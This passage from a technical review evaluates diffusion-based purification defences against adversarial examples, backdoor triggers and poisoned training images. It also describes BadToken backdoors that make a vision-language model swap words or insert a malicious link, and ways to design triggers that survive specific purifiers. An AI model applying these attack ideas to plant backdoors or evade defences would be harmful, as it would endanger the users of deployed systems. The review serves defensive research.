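Kassis and colleagues also conclude that the special features of DiffAttack and DiffHammer are unnecessary once the gradients are correct. The evidence for this is mixed. On ImageNet, with one of the classifiers, DiffAttack was weaker than the standard attack, leaving majority-vote accuracy 9.4 points higher. But in the table above, DiffHammer beats the standard attack on DiffPure by 7 points. Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to random variation, but 7 points is 18 of their 256 images, which is rather a lot for chance.

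With only one purification per picture, the repaired attack left DiffPure at 48.05%, slightly above the two results from 2023. It needed just 10 attack steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 200, so at this setting the gain was mostly in cost. The low 17.19% figure owes a lot to the counting rule, as a comparison with clean accuracy under the same rule makes clear:

| Counting rule for DiffPure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
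|---|---|---|
| One purification (Kang and colleagues) | 89.02% | 46.88% |
| Average of 10 (Wang and colleagues) | 90.98% | 42.54% |
| Majority vote of 10 (Kassis and colleagues) | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| Worst of 10 (clean: Wang and colleagues; robust: Kassis and colleagues) | 76.56% | 17.19% |

The attack lowers accuracy by 42 to 59 points under every rule. The estimates for a single purification now agree fairly well, at about 42% to 48%. This range includes the average of ten purifications, because that average estimates the chance that one random purification gives the right label. A better attack could still lower these estimates, but the original 70.64% is clearly too high.

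Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote over several purified copies of an input instead of a single purification. Ten copies need ten times as much computation, and the vote helps some purifiers more than others. With majority vote, GDMP's robust accuracy was 16.80% against the standard attack.

### A limit on what people notice

In all the CIFAR-10 results so far, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 levels. Kassis and colleagues also tested an attack that instead limits LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, to 0.05, a threshold that earlier work had found imperceptible. Individual colour values can then change by more than 8 levels.

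The attack makes smooth changes that extend across neighbouring pixels, known as low-frequency changes. It learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel so that it can alter areas where people are unlikely to notice. Random noise hides differences between neighbouring pixels fairly well, but a change spread over a whole area is harder to hide.

On CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another. On ImageNet, with a vote over 8 purifications, it was zero with all three classifiers. These results suggest that DiffPure's robustness depends on the kind of change the attacker makes. They are little evidence about its robustness to changes of up to 8 levels, for which the majority-vote figure is still 39.45%. An attacker with a sticker, as in the road-sign example, doesn't have to stay within either limit.

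In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran the low-frequency attack on their own version of DiffPure and also measured 0% robustness. They used only 64 images, but the result comes from a separate group.

### Purifiers that follow a gradient themselves

Some newer purifiers, as well as adding and removing noise, repeatedly adjust a picture to improve a score, using a gradient to choose each adjustment. A proper attack has to account for how that gradient changes with the input, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. Standard software discards the information needed for this unless the programmer tells it not to. The attack then still runs and produces a result, but its gradient leaves out part of the defence.

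MimicDiffusion is an extreme example. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance gradient has no meaningful connection between the input and the label. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% after restoring the connection. That lower figure is the worst of 128 purifications, a very demanding test for any random defence. Under majority vote, MimicDiffusion scored 25.78%, which is still far below the reported figure. It is also well below DiffPure's 39.45%, though the two votes used different numbers of purifications.

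CLIPure's evaluation had a similar fault. One version of CLIPure adjusts its input using a diffusion objective, and the other uses CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. Their published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 88.0% and 91.1%, respectively. Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing gradients and measured 0.0% for both, under the usual limit of 8 levels. Averaging over more random draws would not have revealed the error, because every draw would have lacked the same part of the gradient.

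Wesego and Rooshenas stood to gain from this result because they were proposing a competing purifier. But the choice of settings is unlikely to explain a fall to exactly zero, and they do not conclude that all purifiers of this type are useless.

### Objections and newer defences

Worst of N is the most disputed measure. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that any random defence fails if the attacker has enough tries. A purifier that gets an attacked picture right 99% of the time still has about a 72% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 128 independent runs. N therefore has to match the number of tries the application allows. A login system can lock an account after ten attempts, but someone sending spam can keep trying. In a car, worst of N is the appropriate rule if the software acts on the first camera frame labelled "speed limit", but majority vote is closer if it waits for most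 frames to agree.

The test sets were also small. Lee and Kim used 512 pictures from CIFAR-10, as did Wang and colleagues. Kassis and colleagues used 256 and gave no error bars, citing the computation required. With 256 pictures, the margin of sampling error is about 5 points either way for the 17.19% figure and about 6 for the 39.45% figure. These margins are far too small to explain DiffPure's fall from 70.64%, but they're large enough to make rankings of similar attacks unreliable.

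Kassis and colleagues also left out certified versions of diffusion purification, which run a classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and use the results to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the label. They excluded these versions because the guarantees cover only small changes and can take thousands of runs per picture. That is a fair criticism of the methods' usefulness, but the exclusion means that DiffBreak's results don't refute the guarantees.

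Some purifiers may be hard to attack for reasons other than a broken gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image, and found that some with realistic reconstructions resisted attack. Earlier purifiers scored well until the attacks were corrected, so these defences need further testing, but a high score isn't necessarily an error.

The results of even a good evaluation can depend heavily on the details of the attack, as they did for TARO, a purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas proposed in 2026. TARO combines denoised versions of a picture from several noise levels, taking the broad structure from the noisier ones and the detail from the others. In the main test, which used a 20-step attack with a simplified gradient, the basic version had a robust accuracy of 88.27%. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full purification process, the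 score fell to 71.09%.

To their credit, they published both numbers and checked that TARO's robustness didn't depend on a gradient they had deliberately blocked inside the purifier. But the full test covered only 128 pictures, so the 71.09% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Lee and Kim had also found AutoAttack weaker than a simpler attack with EOT against purifiers of this kind, so a known attack might lower the score further. In the main test, TARO's attack and defence both used 20 random draws per picture, so the results are hard to compare directly with DiffPure's, which used a single purification.

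A second version of TARO adds a model trained on examples of attacks. It scored 87.50% in the full test and 90.10% against the low-frequency attack, though the second score comes from 64 pictures and three trials. If independent tests confirm these scores, they would be a large improvement on DiffPure's. So far they are the developers' own measurements, as CLIPure's 91.1% was.

### Checking an evaluation

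A reader can learn a lot about a reported robust accuracy by looking for the following:

- **The target of the attack.** The attack should work against the purifier and classifier together. An attack computed for the classifier alone mostly measures how well the purifier handles someone who doesn't know about it.
- **The source of the gradient.** Direct gradients through the full process are best. If the test uses BPDA, the adjoint method or a shortened process, look for a comparison with direct gradients on at least a few pictures. For a purifier that follows its own gradient, check that the attack can see that part too.
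- **Random draws and attack steps.** The developers should show that more of either no longer lowers the score much.
- **The counting rule.** One purification, majority vote and worst of N answer different questions. Clean accuracy should use the same rule and the same number of purifications as robust accuracy.
- **The limit on the attacker.** A result for changes of up to 8 levels per colour value doesn't carry over to smooth changes, stickers or anything else outside that limit.
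- **Signs of masking.** Be suspicious if random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack misses, if a larger limit doesn't help the attack, or if some pictures survive when there is no limit at all. The absence of these signs proves little.
- **The number of pictures.** With 128 or 256, ignore differences of a few points.
- **Who ran the attack.** A test by another group, preferably one that tried to break the defence, counts for more than the developers' own.

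## Removing triggers from images before a backdoored model sees them

The purifiers covered so far defend against changes that an attacker keeps faint to avoid notice. A trigger can be as obvious as a bright square if no person checks the images before they reach the model. Because the attacker chooses the trigger instead of computing it, most of the trouble with gradients disappears. The attacker needs a pattern that still works after the purifier has rebuilt the image.

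### What noise does to a patch

At DiffPure's usual setting for CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Turning a black pixel white changes each of its colour values by 2 on the scale from −1 to 1. DiffPure fades this to 1.89, which is about 5.9 standard deviations of the noise. The same calculation for other changes gives:

| Change to a 32 × 32 picture | Shift per colour value | Total shift |
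|---|---|---|
| Faint change of 8/255 everywhere | 0.18 | 10 |
| One pixel from black to white | 5.9 | 10 |
| 3 × 3 patch from black to white | 5.9 | 31 |
| Pattern mixed into the whole picture at 20% | up to 1.2 | up to 65 |

*Shifts are in standard deviations of the noise at t\* = 0.1.*

One white pixel therefore leaves as much evidence as a faint change to all 3,072 values, concentrated in one place. Like the earlier sticker, a patch can disappear only during denoising, if the diffusion model assigns it a low probability in a natural picture and draws something else. Otherwise the model may redraw it.

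The model may also redraw the patch slightly wrong, so that a person would still recognise it but the classifier no longer responds. *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues) measured how fragile triggers are by mixing random noise into triggered CIFAR-10 pictures until the classifier stopped giving the attacker's label. In one example, a small patch stopped working when noise made up 7.5% of the mixture, while stripes across the whole picture worked until noise reached 43%. A low attack success rate after purification is therefore weak evidence that the purifier erased the trigger.

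Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure on 500 CIFAR-10 images with small patches. The attack success rate fell from 99.0% to about 16%. Some patches survived, as the calculation suggests, but most stopped working. They enlarged each image from 32 to 256 pixels a side to suit the diffusion model. This turned a 3 × 3 patch into a 24 × 24 one, which is even easier to tell from noise.

### BDMAE: finding the patch first

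Sun and colleagues proposed a different method, BDMAE, which locates the trigger and repairs only that part of the picture. It uses a masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. Such a model can usually restore the subject of a picture even when three quarters of it is missing. With the default settings, BDMAE works like this:

1. It enlarges the picture to 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into a 14 × 14 grid of squares.
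2. It hides a random 75% of the squares and has the autoencoder refill them. It does this 25 times with different masks, in five rounds of five.
3. It gives each square an image score. The refilled squares from one round add up to a complete picture, which BDMAE compares with the original using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce a trigger that has nothing to do with its surroundings, so similarity is low there and the score is high.
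4. It gives each square a label score. The classifier labels all 25 refilled pictures, and whenever the label differs from the original one, the squares hidden that time gain points.
5. It refines both scores. BDMAE hides half of the most suspicious squares, favouring neighbours because a trigger is usually in one piece, and checks the label again. If the label changes, the hidden squares gain 0.05 and the other suspects lose 0.05. If it doesn't, the adjustment goes the other way. This happens ten times for each score.
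6. It averages the two scores and refills only the squares above a threshold. The final picture combines the results for five thresholds, and BDMAE raises the thresholds if they would select more than a quarter of the picture.

Hiding the sticker on the stop sign changes the label from "speed limit" to "stop", so the squares that cover the sticker get higher scores. The label score works best for small triggers like this, and the image score for large ones.

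In the comparison with DiffPure, BDMAE reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to 0.9%, or 0.7% with a larger autoencoder. In a fuller test with the larger autoencoder, the classifier got 91.1% of triggered pictures and 92.7% of clean ones right. Without a defence, it got 93.3% of clean pictures right. Clean accuracy fell much more on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, from 82.3% to 69.5%, probably because refilled squares lose some of the detail that separates similar classes. The method also has to run the classifier more than 40 extra times for every picture, which could be expensive with a paid cloud service.

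BDMAE assumes that the trigger occupies a small area. Triggers that differ from picture to picture are harder for it to remove, and it left 10.5% attack success for irregular curves on CIFAR-10 and 21.4% for coloured patches on GTSRB's traffic signs. It fails against a trigger that covers the whole picture. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures with a faint pattern mixed into the entire image, and BDMAE lowered attack success only from 99.96% to 99.88%.

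### ZIP: blurring before rebuilding

ZIP, a method from Shi and colleagues, blurs the whole image to damage any trigger in it, without first looking for one. It then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail.

Suppose B stands for blurring a picture by averaging small blocks of pixels and then enlarging it to its old size. Any picture x splits into two parts:

x = Bx + (x − Bx)

ZIP starts from pure noise. At each denoising step, it keeps the content that survived in the blurred input and uses the diffusion model to generate the fine detail. The result stays close to the original picture without copying its fine detail.

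The attacker's trigger p is also in the input, however, and ZIP can't subtract it because the defender doesn't know what it is. Shi and colleagues show that the result is

purified picture = clean picture + Bp + δ

where δ is an error in the fine detail. So the blurred trigger is still there. They argue that Bp is usually negligible, because attackers prefer subtle triggers and because most triggers consist largely of fine detail. This is true of a black-and-white checkerboard, which averages out to plain grey. But a solid white square that lines up with the averaging blocks comes through the blur unchanged.

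Two features of ZIP may help. It lets the diffusion model depart further from the blurred input towards the end of denoising, and for CIFAR-10 it combines blurring with conversion to greyscale in case one of them fails to remove the trigger.

In Shi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced the attack success rate of a patch trigger from 99.98% to 5.53%, and the model classified 79.10% of the triggered images correctly. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole image, ZIP reduced attack success to 7.75%, but the model classified only 57.98% of the triggered images correctly.

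Attack success depends heavily on the strength of the blur. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, averaging over 2 × 2 blocks left the mixed-in pattern with 26.11% attack success. With 4 × 4 blocks, this fell to 8.35%. Moving to 8 × 8 blocks lowered it only slightly further, to 7.69%, and cut clean accuracy from 81.42% to 71.03%. Converting the picture to grey without blurring left attack success at 99.40%.

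### SampDetox: more noise where a trigger is likely

SampDetox is designed to remove a patch without damaging the whole picture. May, Tatro and colleagues (2023) had a similar aim in an earlier method, described in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*. It puts more noise on the pixels that most influence the classifier. Those pixels may include the trigger, but on a clean picture they show the subject. In Yang and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a patch backdoor, clean accuracy was 76.59% with that method, 89.57% with SampDetox and 92.00% without a defence.

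SampDetox first adds weak noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model. It then compares the result with the input, pixel by pixel, adds stronger noise where the two differ most, since those areas may contain a trigger, and denoises again. Yang and colleagues based this on their noise experiment with ten attacks, in which only triggers that changed the picture a lot were hard to disable.

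Both stages were necessary. After the first stage alone, the attack success rate was 6.61% for a patch but 92.33% for the stripes. The second stage reduced these rates to 2.11% and 11.03%. The stripes still hurt accuracy after both stages, with the classifier labeling only 65.06% of those images correctly.

SampDetox can miss a trigger that the diffusion model redraws faithfully in the first stage, because the result then matches the input at the trigger and the second stage adds little noise there. The recommended first stage uses 20 noising steps, or about t* = 0.02 on the usual schedule. At that level, a change from black to white is about 26 standard deviations of the noise, so a faithful copy seems quite likely. Even the strongest noise in the second stage, 120 steps, leaves the change at about 5 standard deviations.

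Yang and colleagues' visibility measure doesn't settle this because it averages over the whole image. A small patch scores about 0.05, which counts as hard to see, even if the patch is bright white.

### SemPurify: rebuilding from a description

Like ZIP, *SemPurify* blurs the picture, but it gives the diffusion model more information about what to restore. An image-tagging model first turns the unblurred input into a list of tags, such as "church", "tower" and "cloudy", and a numerical description of finer detail. A text-to-image model then rebuilds the picture from the blurred version, the tags and the numerical description.

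The idea depends on the tagger ignoring the trigger. In one example, a patch made the backdoored classifier label a church as a dog. The patch also added two tags, "daylight" and "lead to", but neither was related to dogs.

SemPurify's developers tested three classifiers against five attacks each. They also tested CLIP against an attack that uses an invisible pattern:

| Model and data | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on triggered pictures, after |
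|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | 89.4% → 86.3% | 99.9% → 1.2% | 85.0% |
| Classifier, GTSRB | 98.1% → 90.8% | 99.8% → 2.4% | 85.8% |
| Classifier, Imagenette | 86.2% → 83.7% | 89.9% → 3.2% | 82.6% |
| CLIP, Caltech101 | 92.0% → 91.3% | 98.3% → 0.2% | 91.3% |
| CLIP, OxfordPets | 96.0% → 93.4% | 99.3% → 3.2% | 93.3% |

*Classifier figures are averages over the five attacks.*

SemPurify had the best average accuracy on triggered pictures for all three classifiers, compared with 71.7%, 75.3% and 78.8% for ZIP. However, it lowered clean accuracy on traffic signs by 7 points. The methods didn't differ much on CLIP, where ZIP and SampDetox also reduced attack success to about 1% or less on Caltech101 and to 4% to 6% on OxfordPets.

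SemPurify's graded scores, given earlier, come from a super-resolution model, which turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. The model's backdoor made it output a picture of a black bug. Of the five methods tested, SemPurify had the lowest attack score, 0.20, and the highest content score, 0.78. SampDetox scored 0.27 and 0.66, ZIP 0.38 and 0.69, and BDMAE 0.24 and 0.54. Without a defence, the content score was 0.89.

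In an experiment on Imagenette, preserving more detail in the rebuilt pictures improved the classifier's accuracy but also let more attacks succeed. When the trigger was a faint cartoon mixed into the picture, rebuilding with tags alone gave 60.22% accuracy and a 0.31% attack success rate. Using the numerical description alone raised accuracy to 72.58% and attack success to 6.96%. Using both gave 77.65% accuracy and 6.11% attack success. The numerical description comes from the triggered picture, so it probably carries some of the cartoon along with the detail.

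### Which triggers each method removes

The same tests allow a comparison by kind of trigger:

| Trigger on Imagenette | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Patch trained to survive resizing and similar changes | 20.5% | 7.7% | 31.1% | 7.3% |
| Random pattern mixed into the whole picture | 57.0% | 4.6% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| Cartoon mixed into the whole picture | 0.7% | 15.8% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
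| Slight warping of the whole picture | about 98% | 2.3% | about 16% | 1.2% |

*Attack success after the defence. The two approximate figures follow from the published averages.*

BDMAE works well against plain patches but is unreliable against most other triggers. With the cartoon trigger, attack success was only 0.7% after BDMAE, but the classifier labeled only 42.7% of those images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a similar cartoon trigger still succeeded 97.0% of the time after BDMAE.

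SampDetox's results also vary a lot between datasets. After SampDetox, attacks using the random pattern still succeeded 97.7% of the time on Imagenette, but only 0.7% of the time on the smaller CIFAR-10 images. The SemPurify paper shows an Imagenette example in which traces of the pattern are still visible after SampDetox.

ZIP and SemPurify both work well against warping, perhaps because the backdoor depends on small displacements that blurring and redrawing don't preserve. The exact loss of accuracy is uncertain, since the SemPurify paper reports both 82.3% and 76.9% for warped Imagenette pictures under what appear to be the same settings.

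For the sticker on the stop sign, BDMAE may well be the best choice. On GTSRB with a small patch, it reduced attack success to 0.3%, and the classifier labeled 97.7% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 0.4% and 92.8% for SemPurify. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a method to suit it. *BDFirewall* (2025) tries to handle the different cases in one system by dividing triggers into three classes by visibility and removing each class in turn. It attributes ZIP's failures to treating all triggers the same way. However, according to SemPurify's developers, BDFirewall needs some clean images to set its thresholds.

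Natural objects are the hardest triggers to judge. Sun and colleagues pasted small icons of familiar objects and social-media logos onto photographs, and BDMAE reduced the attack success rates of two of these triggers to 1.4% and 1.0% on ten ImageNet classes. These icons are unrelated to the scene, though. Sunglasses fit naturally on a face, so an autoencoder given an image with one lens visible could reasonably reconstruct the other, restoring part of the trigger.

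### Disagreement about simple patches

Small patches look like the easiest case in the table above. But other researchers obtained nearly the opposite result. *Lite-BD* (2026), which proposes a cheaper defence built from several simple image transformations, includes a new test of ZIP and SampDetox on CIFAR-10. The results for a small patch differ sharply from everyone else's:

| Who ran the test | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox |
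|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 0.9% | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 1.1% | 5.5% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 2.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| *SemPurify* | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| *Lite-BD* | – | 100% | 98.8% |

*Attack success on CIFAR-10 after the defence, for patch triggers. Sun and colleagues' figure is an average over several patches.*

Lite-BD's developers had an interest in showing that rival defenses perform poorly, but their results aren't uniformly bad for those defenses. With ZIP, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time when the trigger was a pattern blended into the image and 5.4% when it was a warp, and SampDetox did about equally well. Only patches and a few other strong triggers survived. This fits the noise calculation, since a patch is the trigger that a diffusion model can most easily make out and redraw.

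The choice of patch could explain part of the disagreement. SemPurify's developers used 2 × 2 pixels of random colours, which a blur can merge into one average colour. Blurring would change a solid-coloured patch less. Classifiers may also differ in how closely the trigger must match the original to activate the backdoor. A success rate for "patches" is not very informative unless the researchers give the size and colours.

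Another test supports the less favourable results. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in LLaVA, a language model that also processes pictures. One attack made the model replace a word in its description of a picture, such as "dog" with "cat". In a driving scenario, the same technique could make it describe a red light as green. The other attack added a sentence containing a malicious web link. The researchers then ran the pictures through ZIP.

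| Trigger | Word replaced, before → after ZIP | Sentence added, before → after ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99% → 66% | 100% → 100% |
| Watermark | 94% → 39% | 96% → 37% |
| Logo | 98% → 22% | 100% → 35% |
| Faint noise | 80% → 71% | 41% → 35% |

*Attack success, with 100 test pictures.*

ZIP removed none of the triggers reliably, and in the attack that adds a sentence, the patch worked as well after purification as before. The noise results are harder to interpret because the noise backdoor often went off without its trigger. In the word-replacement attack, it went off on 56% of clean pictures before purification and 73% afterwards. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model may respond to errors in the restored pictures as if they were the trigger, in which case purification itself would set off the backdoor.

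These were ordinary triggers. Yuan and colleagues did not design them to get past ZIP.

### Triggers designed to survive

An attacker who expects a particular transformation can include it in training. ShrinkPad shrinks an image and pads it back to its original size, which changes the trigger's size and position. In Shi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate of an ordinary patch to 9.34%. PhysicalBA, an attack that trains the classifier on transformed versions of its patch, still succeeded 90.50% of the time. ZIP reduced PhysicalBA's success rate to 4.33%, so a trigger prepared for one defence doesn't necessarily survive another. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) covers the same problem for image compression, which can disable a trigger until the attacker adapts it.

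The equivalent attack on ZIP is to run triggered pictures through ZIP and train the classifier on the output, so that it learns to respond to whatever ZIP leaves behind. Shi and colleagues considered this attacker in their evaluation. Their formula also suggests an easier attack, which is to build the trigger from solid blocks that match the blur. Bp then equals p, and ZIP's guidance restores the whole trigger. The diffusion model might still alter the trigger in the last steps, when it has more freedom, but the attacker can try many colours and positions before choosing one.

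Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox against adaptive attacks as well as the ten standard ones. An adaptive attacker might try to design a trigger that the diffusion model reproduces in the first stage, so that SampDetox finds no difference between the original image and the regenerated one.

BDMAE and SemPurify were tested only against attacks that took no account of them. Against BDMAE, an attacker can spread the trigger over more than a quarter of the picture, which is more than the method will refill. Against SemPurify, an attacker could choose a trigger object that the tagger recognises. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses on a face, the tagger may well list "sunglasses", and the text-to-image model will then be instructed to draw them.

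SemPurify also relies on a tagger that nobody has tampered with, and all the methods here need a trustworthy generative model. However, attackers can plant backdoors in diffusion models too.

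## Cleaning poisoned training images before a classifier learns from them

Purifying inputs leaves the backdoor in the model. A defender who controls training can instead purify the training images, so the classifier never learns the attacker's pattern. How well this works depends a lot on whether the poisoned images have the right labels.

### Poison with correct labels

An attacker can get one particular stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign without changing any labels. The attacker slightly alters some pictures of speed-limit signs so that a network's internal representation of them resembles that of the stop sign. A classifier that learns to label these pictures correctly will then probably label the stop sign "speed limit" too. Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope use this method against victims who fine-tune an existing network. Witches' Brew, also called Gradient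 Matching, is designed for victims who train from scratch. Training on its altered pictures pushes the network's weights in the same direction as training on a picture of the stop sign labelled "speed limit" would.

Because these changes are faint, a natural way to try to remove them is to add noise to each image and then denoise it. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) applies this method to the whole training set and also proves a limit on what an attacker can do.

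### From randomized smoothing to a guarantee

The proof adapts randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples. Instead of classifying a picture once, the defender makes many copies with different random noise, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability p. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance r can reduce that probability to, at worst,

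Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, so no change smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, for example, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. The ratio r/σ is the "total shift" calculated earlier for DiffPure, where it was about 10 on CIFAR-10. A guarantee is possible only when this number is small, which means that the noise really does hide the attacker's change.

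Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so p is often too low to be useful. Denoised smoothing therefore cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any classifier, including the denoiser and the original classifier combined.

Hong and colleagues move the noise from the test picture to the training set:

1. They choose σ and find the diffusion step with the matching amount of noise, where (1 − α)/α = σ².
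2. They add that noise to every training picture and remove it with a single pass through a ready-made diffusion model.
3. They train a classifier on the result and record its label for the test picture.
4. They repeat this with fresh noise, ideally more than 1,000 times, and take the most common label.

By this formula, σ = 0.1 is slightly less noise than DiffPure adds at t* = 0.03, and σ = 0.25 corresponds to a t* of about 0.07.

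The vote needs many classifiers. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 on CIFAR-10 with a fast method that took 15 seconds per classifier, or 1.7 days in total on one graphics processor. The classifiers in their attack tests took about 30 minutes each, and at that speed 10,000 would take about 208 days. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with the least noise to 58% with the most.

### How much poison the guarantee covers

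For a given test picture, the guarantee is that the vote is the same as it would have been without the poison. The vote can still be wrong if the classifiers would have made that mistake anyway. The guarantee covers changed pixels in the training pictures, but not changed labels. It also doesn't cover backdoors, because a backdoor attacker alters the test picture as well.

Hong and colleagues give the radius as 0.1, measured over the whole training set. With colour values from 0 to 1, this is enough to change about 650 of the roughly 154 million values in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures by one level out of 255.

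Real poisons are much larger than the radius. The attacks in the tests could change every colour value in a picture by up to 16 levels, which Hong and colleagues convert to a distance of up to 3.48 per picture, or 35 times the radius. The attacker could alter 500 pictures, for a total of up to 1,740 under the paper's definition, which adds up the distances. Smoothing would normally treat the whole training set as one long list of colour values, which gives a maximum distance of about 78.

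More noise can't close this gap. At σ = 1.0, even a unanimous vote by 10,000 classifiers would give a radius of only about 3.2 at 99.9% confidence, which is less than the change from fully altering one picture. Elsewhere, the paper states a guarantee of 2 levels per colour value, or about 0.43 for a single picture, which doesn't change the comparison much.

So the guarantee can't explain why the defence works against real poisons. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks fail even at sizes where the proof certifies nothing. They suggest that either the attacks are weaker than they could be or the proof is too conservative, though both may be true.

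### The seven attacks

Hong and colleagues found that a single training run was enough in the attack tests, so the results below are for ordinary classifiers, without the vote that the guarantee requires. They repeated each attack 100 times with different targets.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, σ = 0.1 | Success, σ = 0.25 | Clean accuracy: none → 0.1 → 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 68.8% | 0% | 0% | 93.6% → 93.3% → 92.7% |
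| Convex Polytope | 12.2% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% → 93.3% → 92.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 0% | 93.5% → 93.3% → 92.7% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 93.2% → 93.3% → 92.6% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 7.0% | 0% | 0% | 93.4% → 93.3% → 92.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 65.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 92.3% → 86.5% → 71.9% |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor | 35.0% | 17.0% | 8.0% | 92.4% → 86.1% → 73.0% |

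*CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 levels by an attacker who knows the victim's network. The last two attacks are on classifiers trained from scratch.*

The paper's abstract reports a fall to 0–16% "with only a negligible drop" in accuracy. That description is fair for fine-tuned classifiers, which lost at most 0.4 points with light noise. Two of those five attacks hardly worked even before cleaning. But classifiers trained from scratch lost about 6 points at σ = 0.1 and about 20 at σ = 0.25.

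Light noise also failed against some attacks that limited the overall change to an image instead of the change to each colour value. At σ = 0.1, Witches' Brew still succeeded 54.0% of the time, down from 71.0%, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. Raising σ to 0.25 reduced the rates to 10.0% and 19.5%, but with the same 20-point loss of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time at σ = 0.1.

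FrieNDs, an uncertified defence, did slightly better than denoising against both from-scratch attacks in the table. The defender computes noise that does little harm to accuracy and adds it to the training images. Witches' Brew succeeded 8.0% of the time against FrieNDs and Sleeper Agent 14.0%, with accuracies of 87.6% and 87.4%. Denoising did better against Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded 0% of the time against denoising and 10.0% against FrieNDs.

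Hong and colleagues tried to recover accuracy by starting from a network already trained on other photographs. At σ = 0.25, this raised accuracy under Witches' Brew from 71.9% to 79.0% and cut the attack's success to zero. It made no real difference under Sleeper Agent, and accuracy under Bullseye Polytope fell from 92.7% to 66.4%.

They also tried training for a few rounds on the poisoned images before switching to the denoised ones, and write that the guarantee still holds. This seems doubtful, because the smoothing argument requires the poison to reach the classifier only after noise has been added, and here the classifier first trains on the poisoned images directly.

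None of the seven attacks was designed with the denoising in mind. Hong and colleagues call current attacks "weak" and want future ones tested against their defence, so the low success rates are best read as evidence about the attacks that existed at the time.

### Sampling near the original picture

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, give up the guarantee and try to keep more accuracy. One version of PureGen uses an energy-based model, a network that gives every picture x a number G(x), its energy, which is low for natural pictures. Poisoned pictures tend to have higher energy than clean ones. PureGen moves each picture downhill in small steps:

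new x = x − s · (gradient of G at x) + √(2s) · ε

where s is the step size and ε is fresh random noise. After about 150 steps, a poisoned picture is closer to its clean original than to its poisoned version. Many more steps would take it too far from both. Bhat and colleagues describe the result as a sample from a region close to the original picture, which makes it unlikely that the exact poison survives.

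The other version adds and removes noise with a diffusion model, using 75 steps. Bhat and colleagues train this model only on the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, so it can't generate realistic pictures from pure noise, which purification doesn't require.

PureGen is slow. On Google's TPU v3 hardware, purifying CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion model, compared with about 3,690 seconds to train the classifier. However, the defender only has to purify each dataset once and can reuse the cleaned images.

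*PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, replaces the many steps with one and reports a speed-up of more than 50 times. It compresses each picture into an 8 × 8 grid of lists of numbers, replaces each list with the nearest of 512 standard ones and redraws the picture from those. A faint change to the pixels should usually lead to the same standard lists, or to ones that don't encode the poison. A second network, trained to tell real pictures from redrawn ones, keeps the output sharp.

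| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% (94.8%) | 44.0% (94.9%) | 46.0% (89.8%) |
| JPEG compression | 0% (90.0%) | 1.8% (92.9%) | 0% (90.4%) |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.0% (93.0%) | 1.4% (92.9%) | 0% (87.5%) |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% (90.9%) | 1.6% (91.0%) | 0% (91.5%) |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% (92.8%) | 1.6% (94.6%) | 0% (91.4%) |

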